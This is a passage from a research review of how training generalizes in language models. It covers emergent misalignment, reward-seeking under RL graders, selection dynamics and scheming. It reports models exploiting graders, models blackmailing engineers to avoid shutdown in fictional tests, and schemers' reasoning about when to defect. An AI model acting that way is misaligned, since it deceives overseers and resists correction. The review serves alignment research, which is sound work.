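These measurements apply to the change that fine-tuning makes, not to the whole network. A small change can have a large effect if the model already has the necessary features, so the norm measures how much a behaviour requires beyond what the model learned in pretraining. "Behave badly" could be an extremely complex rule to learn from scratch but require only a small change in a model that has read about many villains. The result on ordinary text fits this explanation, since it suggests that the general direction was already more important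 in the model than the narrow one.

### How solid is the effect?

Independent work also suggests that narrow solutions are hard to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to push one narrow fine-tuning run towards other solutions. They found no strong runs in which the model stayed better aligned in general while fitting the training data at least as well.

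Zhang and colleagues also took a model's activations on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions worked with both the pretrained model and the instruction-tuned version, so the starting model contains a good deal of information about where misalignment will spread. This favours an explanation based on existing features, although they did not test whether the affected answers were simpler by any general measure.

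Other researchers doubt that the effect is as stable as it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, and a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. But much of this recovery depended on response lengths in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the responses' meaning, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of emergent misalignment.

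Scoring is another problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment rates for the same outputs change substantially with the judge or threshold used, and that the usual score can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. The paper describes the reason for such broad generalization as an open question.

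The comparison between the general and narrow solutions still holds, but these objections limit how far we can extend it. If response length can determine how quickly a model recovers, differences in norm between two solutions may also depend on details of the dataset. A stronger test would be to measure the norms of several possible generalizations first, then predict which one each new dataset will produce.

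### Do models learn to please their graders?

Reinforcement learning creates a similar ambiguity. A grader, often another model, scores each answer, and training reinforces answers with high scores. The model could learn to do the task as its developers intended or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues, tests whether a model follows its grader or another authority, such as users or developers, by changing what the model believes each one wants. The researchers fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 on synthetic documents saying that the two wanted different things, then observed whose wishes each version followed. The versions came from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included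 no safety training, and later versions sided more with the grader.

The versions came from the same run, so differences between separately built models cannot explain the trend. This makes the experiment good evidence that the run made o3 more inclined to please its grader. But the researchers did not measure simplicity. "Do what the grader wants" and "do what the user wants" are both short rules, so shortness alone does not explain why training would favour the first.

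*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports that the trend did not appear in an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. If simplicity alone favoured reward-seeking, we might expect to see it in both models. The two results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on the starting model or on the amount and kind of training.

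### How a trait spreads

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about training pressures with measurements. The researchers, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training pipelines.

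The basic mathematics of selection comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor w, which is larger for answers with higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If T is 1 for answers with some trait and 0 for the rest, then

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, T) / (average of w).

This is a simple form of the Price equation. The covariance, Cov(w, T), is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger values of w. For example, suppose 20% of answers include a polite greeting, and w is 1.6 for these and 1.5 for the others. The average of w is 1.52, so the share of answers with a greeting becomes 0.2 × 1.6 / 1.52, or about 21.1%. The greeting need not have caused any of the extra reward, because answers that include one may tend to be better in other ways.

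*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small policy whose rewards depended on the quality of its actions. As the equation predicted, traits spread if they tended to occur in high-quality actions and declined if they tended to occur in low-quality ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with high rewards.

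So a trait's starting share matters as well as its advantage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses both to predict how behaviours will change during reinforcement learning. A behaviour that occurs in a share π of attempts gets reinforced only in those attempts, and its alternatives only in the rest. If its rewards are g standard deviations higher than theirs, the report's formula for its log-odds is approximately

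rate of change = 2κηg × π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant for the training recipe, estimated from a single run. We can solve this equation for how long a behaviour takes to reach half of all attempts:

| Starting share | Time to reach 50%, in units of 1/(2κηg) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 |

A behaviour that starts at 0.1% would need about 76 times the advantage of one that starts at 10% to reach 50% in the same time. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores similar head starts under the name "rich-get-richer dynamics".

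Simplicity could affect a behaviour's starting share, since a network may be more likely to produce simple behaviours before it receives any reward. But imitating people or earlier models also makes some behaviours common, whatever their complexity. Developers can measure the starting share by counting, and can then use the formula without knowing what produced that share.

### Why varied training could favour general strategies

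The framework by van der Weij and colleagues predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because every environment in reinforcement learning has a reward.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose every 100 updates in which a strategy helps double its weight, while the model's default behaviour keeps a weight of 1. A habit that helps in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.01 there. A strategy that helps everywhere, such as working out what the grader wants, starts with just 0.00001. Training consists of 2,000 updates divided equally among the environments:

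| Number of environments | Final weight of each local habit | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 10.5 |

With one environment, the local habit keeps its thousandfold lead. With ten, each local habit gets only 200 useful updates while the general strategy still gets all 2,000, so the general strategy ends up far ahead. The result changes only because the general strategy is trained in every environment, as the complexity of the habits and the strategy stays the same.

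An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out less probable and still dominate if training was diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes was almost straight on logarithmic scales.

One objection is that many harmless abilities also work across environments. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which probably generalizes well without being a form of reward-seeking. The same is true of careful reasoning and of trying to do what the user wants. Varied training should strengthen all of these, so variety alone does not favour a bad strategy over a good one. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over serving the user mainly where graders make mistakes that a model can exploit, so correcting those mistakes might do more good than making training less varied.

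This helps to explain why variety improved the CoinRun agent but could have a worse effect on a language model. When the coin was moved to new places, going right brought less reward than getting the coin. If a language model is trained in new environments whose graders can also be fooled, reward-seeking still brings as much reward as before.

### When alignment training carries over

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as widely as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic using older Claude models. Earlier tests had put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

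In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to give good advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour fell to about zero in one test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. Training on situations much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

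According to Clauday's summary of the work, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced blackmail in one test from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the same responses reduced it to 3%. Training on three million tokens of advice on dilemmas was as effective as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

A bias towards short descriptions might explain these results. A reason such as "people should be able to correct an AI system" covers many cases briefly, whereas a list of good actions would need a new entry for each case. The results might also arise because the written reasoning gives the model more information about each case, because the model can reuse that reasoning in new situations, or because it strengthens features the model already has from reading about ethical people. Kutasov and colleagues compared training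 data by its effects on behaviour, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Seven months later, however, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change what the model does only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, because Kutasov and colleagues had also found that some training data did little to improve results beyond the test it resembled.

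Training for good behaviour often has narrow effects, even though "behave well" is as short a rule as "behave badly". This is a problem for any claim that networks always prefer the general rule because it is simpler. Perhaps a model that already behaves well in most situations gives good answers to most new examples, so they produce small gradients and hardly change its weights. Bad medical advice, by contrast, differs from the model's usual answers in nearly every example. If so, how far each behaviour spreads depends on how much the training data differs from what the starting model already does, not on how simple the two rules are.

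### Simplicity and its rivals

The same behaviour is often simple, reused and built on existing features, so the effects of these properties are hard to separate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that pursue whatever makes training favour them. Like schemers, these systems have a single goal for all contexts. The post suggests that training might favour having a single goal because of regularization or a preference for simplicity, or because a widely useful pattern of thought gets reinforced in more situations.

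Reuse and simplicity lead to different predictions when a strategy is complex but widely useful, or simple but seldom useful. Long division takes more steps to describe than "always answer 7", but training on varied arithmetic will reinforce only long division. Reuse also depends on what the training environments contain, so developers can estimate it by counting the environments where a strategy would help. That is far easier than estimating the strategy's program length inside a large model.

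The features a model already has explain some differences that reuse cannot. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from pretraining for different problems, and that choosing among these strategies can matter more than improving them. If two strategies would be equally useful but only one appeared in the pretraining data, that one starts with a large advantage. For a pretrained model, a low-level measure of the change from the starting weights, as in the comparison of general and narrow misalignment, is therefore more informative than one of the finished network.

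Whether scheming survives training may depend on whether the system reuses the reasoning behind it for other tasks. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a schemer's extra reasoning about when to defect might gradually disappear if it never affects behaviour in training, leaving a system that just seeks reward. But if that reasoning is part of a general planner that the system uses for every task, training keeps reinforcing it.
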